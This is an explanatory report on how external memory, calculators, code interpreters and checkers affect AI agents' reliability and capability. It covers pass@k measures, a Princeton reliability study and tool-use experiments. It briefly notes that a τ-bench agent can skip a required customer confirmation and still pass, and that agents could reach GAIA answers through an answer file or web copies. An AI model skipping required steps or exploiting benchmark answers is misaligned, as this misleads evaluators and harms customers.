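# External memory and checking tools in AI agents: reliability and range of action

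## What are external memory and checking tools, and how does an agent use them?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It produces an action, such as a search or a command, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Most agents come with additions such as a calculator, a search engine, a place to keep notes, or a program that tests whether an answer obeys some rule. External memory consists of records stored outside the model that the model can read later. A checking tool, or verifier, is a program that accepts or rejects something the model proposes.

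Developers add external memory and checking tools because a language model on its own has well-known weaknesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers build agents, lists hallucination (fluent statements that are false), weak memory, sensitivity to the wording of a request, and limited ability to check the outcome of a long task.

### The model and the loop around it

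A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. It usually picks each new token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same request can produce different answers. Because the weights stay fixed, they hold no record of the exchange. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, calls the model stateless because it keeps nothing between calls except what the calling program puts back into its input.

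A model can take account of current facts, such as today's customer or this morning's prices, only if they are in its context window, the limited amount of text it can attend to in one call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that this limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes. Each tool result is added to the text for the next call, so an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls on one request can fill the window. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. The model can no longer see anything the shorter version leaves out, which is one reason to keep notes outside the window.

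A model by itself only turns text into text. The scaffold is the software that calls the model, carries out what it proposes, and calls it again. Many engineers call this software a "harness" instead, but usage varies. Some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run, such as instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that then executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction because in practice the running software keeps rebuilding what was assembled beforehand. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the harness runs the loop and the scaffold gives the model access to tools. These distinctions matter little for how tools affect an agent, so "scaffold" here means everything around the model.

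Guo and colleagues divide the scaffold's work into six jobs: turning raw signals into text, selecting what enters the context window, running the loop, executing actions, storing files and logs, and checking or restraining what happens. Scaffolds differ in the tools they offer. *SkVM* (2026) notes that some come with web search and a rich set of file tools, while others have little more than reading, writing and running commands. The actions available to the same model can therefore differ considerably between products.

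The link between model and outside program is the tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the usual sequence:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's request along with a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model returns a structured request that names one of the tools and fills in its arguments.
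3. The developer's program runs the tool.
4. It calls the model again with the earlier messages, the request and the result.
5. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, normally because it has produced a final answer.

The model receives only a tool's description and results, and never sees the tool's code or runs it. This is also true of tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search. A tool call is therefore a proposal, which the scaffold can validate, repair or reject before the tool runs.

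### One refund from start to finish

Agents are often tested on customer service tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated online shop in which an agent looks up orders, uses a calculator, and returns or exchanges goods under a written policy. A similar, invented case shows how the parts work together.

A customer writes that a 20 percent discount code failed on her order and that the shop overcharged her. The scaffold puts her message, the shop's instructions and the list of tools in the context window, then calls the model.

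The model first produces a call to the order-lookup tool, with her order number as the argument. The lookup program queries the shop's database and returns the record: two lamps at $48.00 each, no discount, 8 percent sales tax, $103.68 in all. The scaffold adds only this record, not the rest of the database, to the context and calls the model again. If the model had copied the order number incorrectly, the lookup would have returned an error or, worse, another customer's order.

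Next, the model has to decide how to calculate the amount, which the calculator can't do for it. The model writes the expression 96.00 × 0.20, and the calculator returns 19.20. If the model had written the wrong expression, the calculator would still have evaluated it exactly, but the amount would have been wrong.

The model then calls the memory tool to open a note on discount refunds. The storage program returns the note, which describes an earlier case where a customer complained a second time because the refund had left out the tax on the overcharge. To include the tax, the model sends a new expression, 19.20 × 1.08, to the calculator, which returns 20.736, or $20.74 to the nearest cent. The storage program only fetches the file, so the model has to judge whether the note is true and whether it applies to this order.

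Before paying the refund, the model submits the order number, the amount and the customer's card to a policy checker, an ordinary program with fixed rules: the order must be less than 30 days old and have no earlier refund, the amount must not exceed what the customer paid, and anything over $50 needs a manager's approval. The checker accepts the request. It would also have accepted $19.20, because none of its rules concerns tax.

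Finally, the model produces a call to the payment service with the amount and the card. The payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation number. This is the first step that changes the shop's accounts. The model then replies to the customer, and the loop ends because the reply contains no tool call.

In this version the model requested the check, but it could have gone straight from the calculator to the payment. Sypherd and Belle (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, distinguish explicit tool use, where the model's output invokes the tool, from implicit use, where the developer's program invokes it whatever the model does. A shop that wanted to be sure of the check would choose implicit use and have the scaffold run the policy program on every payment call. The shop in τ-bench enforces only some of its rules. Its exchange tool returns an error if the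 order has not yet arrived. Its policy also requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can issue the return without asking and still score as successful.

### Kinds of tool, and the difference between reading and writing

The refund used each of the main kinds of tool once or more.

| Function | Examples | What the program supplies | What remains for the model |
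|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Calculator, code interpreter | The result of an expression or program | Deciding what to compute |
| Looking up | Order database, web search | Data or text from outside the model | Wording the query, judging what comes back |
| Remembering | Note files, archive of past cases | Records from earlier steps or tasks | Deciding what to save and when it applies |
| Checking | Policy rules, unit tests, a second model | A verdict, sometimes with a reason | Making the proposal, responding to a rejection |
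| Acting | Payment service, email, file editor | A change in the world | Deciding whether to act, and on what |

(A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the expected one.)

One program can serve several of these functions. Sypherd and Belle count calculators and code execution among the means of verification, since either can confirm a figure that the model has produced. The most versatile of these tools is a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. It can average a column in a spreadsheet and, if it has access to the file, overwrite the spreadsheet.

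That last example moves from read actions, which only retrieve information, to write actions, which change something outside the agent, such as a bank balance, a file or somebody's inbox. Of the 15 tools in the τ-bench shop, seven write to the database. One of the other eight hands the customer over to a human, which is also a write action under the definition above because it gives a person work to do. The distinction matters because a failed search wastes a little time, whereas a mistaken payment may be hard to recover.

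Software cannot always determine from the outside whether a tool only reads data or can also change it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI applications, therefore has one label that marks a tool as read-only and another that marks it as destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By default, a tool without labels counts as able to write and possibly destructive. Labels are only hints, so a read-only label does not guarantee that a tool cannot change data.

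Reading can also make writing possible. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) applies the τ-bench design to a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and someone has to find the passage that names a tool before it can be used. An agent that searches badly therefore lacks both information and the tools that the information would have given it.

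### Kinds of external memory

The context window is a kind of short-term memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists a scratchpad for work in progress and a database for long-term memory. The scratchpad and database are external memory, and their contents fall roughly into working notes, records of past tasks, and lessons from those records.

Working notes hold information for the current task, such as a list of remaining steps, an intermediate figure, or a decision and the reason for it. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, another page of the Claude documentation, describes a directory of files that the model can list, read, create, edit and delete through tool calls. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's software adds an instruction for the model to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context window may be reset at any moment. For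 software projects that run over several sessions, Anthropic recommends that the agent write a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session, then read both at the start of each later session and update the log at the end.

A record of a past task is its trajectory, the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, treats simply storing trajectories as the most basic form of memory. For the refund, the trajectory would include the order record, both calculations, the note, the verdict and the payment. Such a record is accurate but long, and it keeps all the agent's mistakes along with its correct steps.

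Lessons are shorter, and a system can get them in two ways. Reflection, as Luo and colleagues call it, turns a single finished trajectory into a critique or a correction, such as the note about tax. What they call experience extracts general rules from a batch of similar trajectories, and these rules are much shorter than the batch. After 50 failed discount codes, for example, a system might arrive at the rule that any refund of part of a price should include the tax on that part. A language model often writes the lesson, so it can be wrong even when the record behind it is right.

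Sypherd and Belle propose that an agent store an item in long-term memory only if it makes sense on its own, concerns something stable about the task, the user or the surroundings, and will stay useful for a long time. In their running example, an assistant that plans meals for somebody who eats fish but no meat remembers that the shop no longer stocks corn, but not what is in the kitchen today. By the same criteria, the refund agent should remember the tax lesson but not the $20.74 figure.

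However it came about, a stored item has no effect until it reaches the context window. The formal model in Luo and colleagues makes this explicit. Call the whole memory *M* and the agent's observation at step *t* *o*ₜ. A retrieval procedure picks out a part of the memory, and the model then draws its action *a*ₜ:

*m*ₜ = Retrieve(*M*, *o*ₜ)

*a*ₜ ~ π(*a*ₜ | *I*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *I* stands for the standing instructions, and π for the probabilities that the model, with its fixed weights, gives to the possible actions. *M* appears in the second line only through *m*ₜ, so even an excellent note has no effect on the action if the retrieval procedure doesn't pick it out. The simplest procedures keep the latest entries in view. Others convert each entry into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and fetch the entries closest to the current situation. Still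 others keep the entries in database tables or in a network of linked facts.

### Two possible effects

Additions like these can make an agent's decisions more reliable and widen the range of what it can do. An agent that usually gets the refund right may do so more often with a calculator for the multiplication and a policy program that blocks amounts the rules forbid. Without a payment service, an agent can only describe a refund, and without the order database it has no figures to start from. One addition may have both effects. The note from the earlier case reminds an agent that sometimes forgets the tax, and it makes a correct refund possible for an agent that would never have considered the tax. Separating the two effects takes repeated attempts at the same tasks, because a single score before and after the addition does not distinguish them.

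## How can more reliability be told apart from more capability?

Suppose an agent solves 50 percent of a set of tasks, and then 70 percent after a developer gives it a new tool. The agent may have become more reliable at tasks it could already do, with its chance of success on every task rising from 0.5 to 0.7. Or it may have become able to do new tasks. In that case, it used to solve five tasks in ten every time and fail the other five every time, and it now solves seven in ten every time. Its reliability has not changed, because it got the same result on every attempt at a given task both before and after it had the tool. Average accuracy is 70 percent in both cases because it counts successes without regard to how they are distributed across tasks.

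### Measures that use repeated attempts

Running every task several times separates the two cases. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If a task has a chance *p* of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An evaluator works out these values for each task and then averages them over the tasks. With *k* = 4, the two changes look like this:

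| | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 0.5 chance | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Every task has a 0.7 chance | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Five tasks in ten always solved | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Seven tasks in ten always solved | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When the agent becomes more likely to succeed at every task, pass^4 roughly quadruples, while pass@4 barely changes because it was already close to 1. Both measures rise by the same amount if the agent instead becomes able to do two new tasks.

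At *k* = 1 both measures equal accuracy. As *k* grows, pass@k rises toward the share of tasks within the agent's capability boundary, meaning those it solves at least once given enough attempts, and pass^k falls toward the share it always solves. Which measure matters depends on the use. A programmer with good tests can run a coding agent four times and keep the version that works, so pass@4 is the relevant measure. A shop's refund agent gets one attempt per customer, and four customers with the same problem all expect the right amount. Yao and colleagues used pass^k in τ-bench for that kind of work.

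Evaluators don't know *p* exactly, so they estimate both measures from recorded runs. Suppose an agent succeeded in three of five runs. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain only successes and one contains only failures, so the estimate is 0.3 for pass^2 and 0.9 for pass@2. Putting the observed rate of 0.6 into the formulas would instead give 0.36 and 0.84, which makes the agent look more consistent than the evidence supports.

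The boundary is harder to measure than its definition suggests. A task with a 1 percent chance of success lies inside it, yet an evaluator who makes 100 attempts will see no successes more than a third of the time. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Luck can also make the boundary look too wide. Answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss gives a pass@4 (the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts) of 0.94. A high pass@k is good evidence of capability only where a lucky success is unlikely, as when the task is to write a working program or alter a database correctly.

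### Gains, regressions and the rerun baseline

Averages also hide which tasks changed. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves after an addition, and regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails. If *A* is the old accuracy, then

new accuracy = *A* × (1 − regression) + (1 − *A*) × gain

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. With a new memory store, it solves 20 of the 40 it had failed (a gain of 0.5) and fails 12 of the 60 it had solved (a regression of 0.2). Accuracy rises by only 8 points, from 60 to 68 percent, but the outcome changes on 32 tasks. A customer whose refunds the agent used to process correctly may find that they now fail.

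Some of those reversals would have happened without the memory store. If every task has a 0.5 chance of success, running the same agent again will, on average, solve half of the tasks it failed before (a gain of 0.5) and fail half of the tasks it solved before (a regression of 0.5). A fair comparison therefore needs a second run without the addition. Only the difference between that run and the run with the addition counts as the addition's effect.

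The rerun also distinguishes the two cases in the example at the start. When the success rate on every task rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain is 0.7 and the regression is 0.3, compared with a baseline of 0.5 for both. When the agent goes from reliably solving five tasks to reliably solving seven, the gain is 0.4 and the regression is zero, compared with a baseline of zero for both. Without the baseline, the first tool would appear to open up more new tasks than the second, even though the agent could already solve every task in the first case some of the time.

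Developers easily run into this problem because the natural way to test a fix is to rerun the tasks the agent failed. Any agent with some randomness will do better on those tasks the second time, even if the fix does nothing.

Reruns are still needed when a model's randomness is turned down. Most models have a temperature setting, and at zero the model picks the most likely token at each step instead of sampling from several candidates. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study of 15 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and repeated runs still diverged. They point to causes other than sampling, such as rounding in the arithmetic and how a busy server groups requests.

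When some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, the changes can nearly cancel out in average accuracy. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Same Question, Different Answers* when they changed only the wording of questions. They gave 13 models, none newer than GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, factual and mathematical questions along with paraphrases that had passed automatic checks for identical meaning. Human annotators of about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks 92 to 98 percent of the time. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than about five percentage points, but up to 23 percent of questions received a different verdict. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by half a point between the original wording and the majority verdict over all wordings, but the two verdicts disagreed on 16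 percent of the questions.

Faghih and colleagues also count the questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and those it answers correctly in every wording. The two counts are like pass@k and pass^k, with wordings in place of attempts. They treat the first count as an upper estimate of what the model knows and call the difference between the counts the reliability gap. Their interpretation is plausible for questions with a precise numerical answer, though each additional wording gives the model another chance to guess. The models answered single questions without acting in steps, so the study does not measure the size of the effect in agents.

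### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions measures only part of what people mean by reliability. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents do not yet fit this definition, because nobody can list the conditions an agent will meet or say in general what counts as a failure. They instead took four concerns that recur, under different names, in aviation, nuclear power, cars and other fields where failures kill people. They measure these concerns with twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1. In the main metrics below, *p̂* is the share of runs of a task that succeeded, *c* is the agent's stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

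| Dimension | What it concerns | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the same task ends the same way each time | Average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)² |
| Robustness | Whether success survives a disturbance | Accuracy under disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence tracks its success | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² |
| Safety | How frequent and how severe violations are | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of violations) |

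Over five runs, a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. For the agent whose chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on every task, the underlying score rises only from 0 to 0.16. The agent that goes from always succeeding on five tasks to always succeeding on seven scores 1 throughout. Five runs are few enough for luck to raise the measured score. An agent with a 0.5 chance of success on every task will score 0.2 on average, because some tasks will come out four-to-one or unanimous by chance.

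Other consistency metrics compare an agent's actions, and the money and time it spends, across runs. Two runs may contain the same mix of searches and file edits in a different order, which makes the agent harder to audit even when both succeed.

The researchers tested robustness in three ways. They injected faults such as failed calls and authentication errors with a probability of 0.2, they renamed fields and changed date formats, and they paraphrased the instructions. An agent that solves 60 percent of tasks normally and 54 percent with faults has a fault robustness of 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.9. Fault robustness matters for external tools because each tool is one more thing that can fail. A robust agent will retry a search that timed out or use another source, while a brittle one may take the error message to mean that no results exist. But because the ratio compares two averages, it doesn't show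 which tasks the agent solved, and neither does accuracy. An agent that fails ten tasks under faults that it normally solves, and solves ten that it normally fails, would still score 1.

The predictability metrics use the agent's rating of its own confidence, from 0 to 100, after finishing a task. A rating of 90, or 0.9, adds 0.81 to the squared error if the task failed and only 0.01 if it succeeded. Separate metrics measure calibration (whether tasks rated 80 succeed 80 percent of the time) and discrimination (whether successes receive higher ratings than failures). An agent that rates every task 70 and succeeds on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a shop decide which refunds a person should look at.

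Safety here means only whether the agent stays within limits, such as verifying identity or charging the right amount, and how bad the consequences are when it does not. A language model judges both from the record of the run. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety because an average would hide a rare catastrophe among many uneventful runs.

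### What the Princeton study found

The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, they used the 26 of 50 airline customer service tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. An early preprint covered 14 models. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

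The later results replace the earlier ones because they correct flaws in the method as well as adding a model. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, explains that the original consistency formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. The team also blocked several ways agents could reach GAIA's answers, including a file containing the correct answer and copies of the benchmark on the web.

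Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability. One agent with 50.3 percent accuracy scores 0.55 for consistent outcomes and 0.96 for robustness to paraphrase, while another with 49.9 percent accuracy scores 0.67 and 0.87. Their accuracy gives almost no reason to choose between them, but the first is better suited to a service where customers phrase things in many ways, and the second to one where the same request must end the same way.

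Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress brought large gains in accuracy and only small ones in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The picture varies by metric:

- Fault robustness is close to its ceiling, with 12 of the 15 agents at 0.95 or above on the dashboard.
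- Robustness to paraphrase differs more, from 0.76 to 0.96.
- Calibration has improved in recent models, while discrimination on GAIA has not and in some cases has become worse.
- Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. The least accurate agent fails five tasks in six but still scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, because repeatedly failing the same task counts as consistent. This raises the bottom of the overall reliability scale and leaves less room for improvement to show. Another way to compare agents is by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The best agents' shortfall in accuracy is about three-quarters smaller than the worst agents' (20 percent against 83), and their shortfall in reliability is a little under three-fifths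 smaller (0.13 against 0.31). Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than in the raw scores.

The predictability formula, by contrast, may understate how far reliability lags behind capability. An agent that always claims to be certain receives a predictability score exactly equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can raise its score just by solving more tasks. Some of the measured rise in reliability may therefore only reflect higher accuracy.

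In *New Paper*, their essay on the results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that the distinction between reliability and accuracy will not matter once accuracy is high enough. The objection holds for a perfect agent, which would also be perfectly consistent. But they argue that in high-stakes, unattended work, accuracy would have to reach between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before it stopped mattering how the agent fails in the remaining cases, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. They also concede that progress in reliability, though slower than in accuracy, is not necessarily slow. A straight line through their data would reach full reliability in about three years, although they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before.

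The study does not cover deliberate attacks, groups of agents, sessions long enough for small errors to accumulate, service availability, or ease of maintenance. Each benchmark had one scaffold, and on 26 tasks a single success changes the score by almost four percentage points. The most important limitation for the question of tools is that the researchers compared models without adding or removing a calculator, a memory store or a checker. Their metrics could be used to measure how such a tool affects reliability, but their results do not show the effect.

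### Where the distinction blurs

Reliability and capability are easiest to separate on short tasks, because small error rates compound over long ones. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ. Over 20 steps, raising *q* from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from 36 to 82 percent.

Over 100 steps, the same improvement raises the agent's success rate from 0.6 percent to 37 percent. The chance of at least one success in four attempts rises from about 2 percent to 84 percent. Strictly speaking, the task was inside the capability boundary from the start, since 170 attempts would produce one success on average. In practice nobody would run it that many times, so a tool that only removes slips from steps the agent already knew how to take lets it do a task it could not do before. A claim about an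 agent's boundary therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

The arithmetic is a guide, not a forecast. It assumes the same success rate for every step, although reading an order record and interpreting an ambiguous policy differ in difficulty. *the exponent borrows two things nobody has measured*, from TinyFish, a company that builds agents that use the web, points out that evaluations have not supplied a single per-step rate for the formula. The formula also ignores recovery. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, a step that goes right 95 percent of the time behaves like one that goes right 97.5 percent of the time, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36 to 60 percent. But one early mistake can also cause several more. An agent that misreads an order number at step two may carry out every later step correctly on the wrong order.

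Some evidence suggests that the most capable models are not the most reliable on long tasks. TinyFish's *the non determinism budget* describes an April 2026 study of 396 tasks and more than 23,000 runs, in which capability and reliability rankings diverged as tasks became longer. The most capable models had the highest breakdown rates, up to 19 percent, apparently because they attempted more ambitious plans. This is a second-hand account from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, so it carries less weight than the Princeton results.

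METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to do it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length it completes four times in five. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or roughly an hour and a half. The actual figure is much shorter because the model failed a fair number of short tasks while succeeding at some long ones. For anyone who needs four successes in five, the usable task length is about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon.

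These estimates are rough. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the longer horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR raised that estimate to 320 minutes on a revised set of tasks, and a correction it made in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that limit by the spring of 2026. A horizon also averages over different tasks of similar length, so a model that solves the same half of the tasks on every attempt has the same horizon as one that solves every task on half of its attempts.

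## Do calculators and code execution correct errors or open up new problems?

A calculator can correct a model's mistake only when the model sets up the right calculation but gets the wrong result. *Program-aided Language Models* (PAL; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such mistakes matter in school word problems. It compared a model that wrote out its reasoning and did its own arithmetic with one that wrote its reasoning as a short Python program for an interpreter to run, then repeated the comparison with much larger numbers in the same problems. The larger numbers didn't change the reasoning required, so most of any further loss of accuracy should come from calculation. Accuracy fell steeply when the model did its own arithmetic and much less when the interpreter did it.

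Models have become better at arithmetic since 2022, but running code still helps them. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights, to switch between reasoning in words and running Python. They tested each trained model on competition mathematics with and without the interpreter. The table gives accuracy in percent.

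| Problem set | 4B, text only | 4B, with code | 30B, text only | 30B, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 61.0 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

Every score rises by roughly 8 to 18 points. Without tools, the larger model does at least as well as the original on all five sets, and the smaller one on four, so the training did not create this gap by weakening the models' text-only reasoning. In the first four rows, accuracy could rise simply because the models make fewer slips on problems they already solved some of the time. This is a harder explanation to apply to the last row, APEX 2025, which consists of Olympiad problems that most open models almost never solve. The larger model solved none of them without code.

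Running code does not correct a mistake in how a problem is set up. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model without the extra training counted distinct arrangements and got 2,420 ÷ 32, or 75.625, which must be wrong because a count is a whole number. The model called Python once, at the end, and wrote the same false assumptions into the program. The program hid the error by rounding down, and the model answered 75. The trained model ran code at each stage of the same method and reached the correct answer, 88.

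Models also need practice with a tool. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models in the older Qwen 2.5 family tended to be less accurate on mathematics problems when they had access to Python. The models often did not print the final value, so the interpreter returned nothing. Across most models and problem sets, runs with wrong answers also used more computation than runs with right ones, even among problems of similar difficulty. Su and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. A model that is already on the wrong track may make more tool calls.

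### The argument that tools enlarge what a model can do

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a tool lets a model do something it could not do before. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried to prove it mathematically. They consider the trajectories that a model has a reasonable chance of producing. For a problem *x*, let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model produces trajectory *y*, and choose a small threshold ε, such as 1 percent. The model's empirical support is the set of trajectories that reach the threshold:

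supp(*p*, ε) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ ε }

Their theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the support of a text-only model lies strictly inside the support of the same model with a tool. The proof has two halves. First, the model with the tool can write anything the text-only model can, because it can choose never to call the tool. Second, some trajectories are within reach only with the tool. Lin and Xu imagine a problem whose solution requires a random string of *m* bits, which the tool returns on request. No amount of reasoning reveals the string, so a model without the tool has to guess it, with a chance of 2⁻ᵐ. If *p* is the probability with the tool and *q* the probability without it, then

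*q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) × 2⁻ᵐ

If the string has 20 bits and the model with the tool succeeds half the time, the text-only model succeeds about once in two million attempts. Any threshold between those two probabilities puts the trajectory inside the tool-using model's support and outside the text-only model's.

This proof suits some tools better than others. A customer's order record is like the random string, since a model can't deduce it and has almost no chance of guessing it. Lin and Xu extend the argument to search engines for the same reason. But given enough steps, a model could in principle work out in words anything a calculator computes from numbers the model already has. For calculators and code, Lin and Xu's second argument, about length, matters more.

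A trajectory's token count includes the prompt, the model's output, and everything that passes to and from the tools. Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible under a budget of *B* tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out within that budget. A Python loop of a few dozen tokens can check ten million numbers. Writing out the same check in words takes 50 million tokens, even at five tokens per number. For any budget, there is a problem size at which the written-out check no longer fits but the program still does.

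The argument depends on the program staying short. One line of Python can solve 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, but the model saves little if it first has to type in a million coefficients. The data must already be in a file or follow a rule that the program can apply. The theorem also applies to strategies rather than problems, so the model needs the tool only if it can't find a shorter method. For example, writing out every addition to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million is impractical, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the total in one line.

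### What many attempts show

Lin and Xu tested their claim on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful kinds of attempt more likely, to train a version to use Python. They compared it with a text-only model at up to 256 attempts per problem. Omni-MATH-512 contains the 512 hardest problems in a larger collection that a program can grade reliably.

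| Problem set | pass@1, text only | pass@1, with code | pass@256, text only | pass@256, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63% | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| AIME 2025 | 52% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 36% | 51% | 68% | 82% |

If code only prevented slips, the gap between results with and without it should close as attempts accumulate, because even a model that slips often should make at least one attempt without a slip in 256 tries. On AIME 2024 the gap does shrink by more than half. The set has only 30 problems, so the remaining difference is 29 solved against 27. AIME answers are also whole numbers below 1,000, so 256 random guesses would include the right one more than a fifth of the time.

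On Omni-MATH the gap barely changes, from 15 points to 14. The model with code solves 420 problems at least once, and the text-only model solves 350. With code, the model needs eight attempts to match the text-only model's score at 256. The text-only model therefore can't solve many of these problems in any number of attempts that a user is likely to pay for. It might still solve them with more attempts, since its score rose by 2.6 points between 128 and 256.

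To test whether code helps only on problems that call for a standard algorithm, Lin and Xu had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (abstract) to 5 (solvable by a textbook algorithm). Code gave the largest advantage on problems scored 5, but the model with code still led by about 9 points at 256 attempts on the most abstract problems.

Many solutions combined insight with computation. One problem asks how many pairs (*m*, *n*), with neither number above 100, allow a polygon with *m* sides of one length and *n* of another to fit in a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The model first derived an equation with one unknown, which the interpreter could not have found. It then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs, a task the model could hardly have done in words, and printed 940.

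Part of the measured gap may come from reinforcement learning rather than code. The version with code had gone through reinforcement learning, whereas Lin and Xu describe the text-only baseline only as Qwen3 8B. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two influences by testing four versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without code and with and without reinforcement learning. Code raised pass@k, but as *k* grew, the versions without reinforcement learning caught up with the trained ones or overtook them, even when both had code.

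In these tests, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, while code widened the range of problems it could solve. If the same is true of Qwen3-8B, training may explain some of the gap Lin and Xu found with one attempt, but little of the gap with 256 attempts.

Learning from a stronger model can have a different effect. In text-only tests, Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on outside solutions raised its pass@k. Cheng and colleagues first trained their models on a larger model's solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Their 30-billion-parameter model, using code, solved 82.5 percent of BeyondAIME problems on a single attempt, whereas the original model with code available solved 68 percent in at least one of four attempts.

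### Does anything get worse when a model receives a tool?

The first half of Lin and Xu's proof assumes that a model with a tool can behave exactly as it did without one. The model doesn't have to call the tool, but having it may change what the model usually does. Suppose the support includes only trajectories with a probability above 1 percent, and a text-only model produces one correct trajectory 1.5 percent of the time. If the version with the tool uses code in half its attempts instead, that trajectory drops to 0.75 percent and leaves the support. Strictly, this half of the proof covers only trajectories with a probability above zero, which is weaker than the theorem needs.

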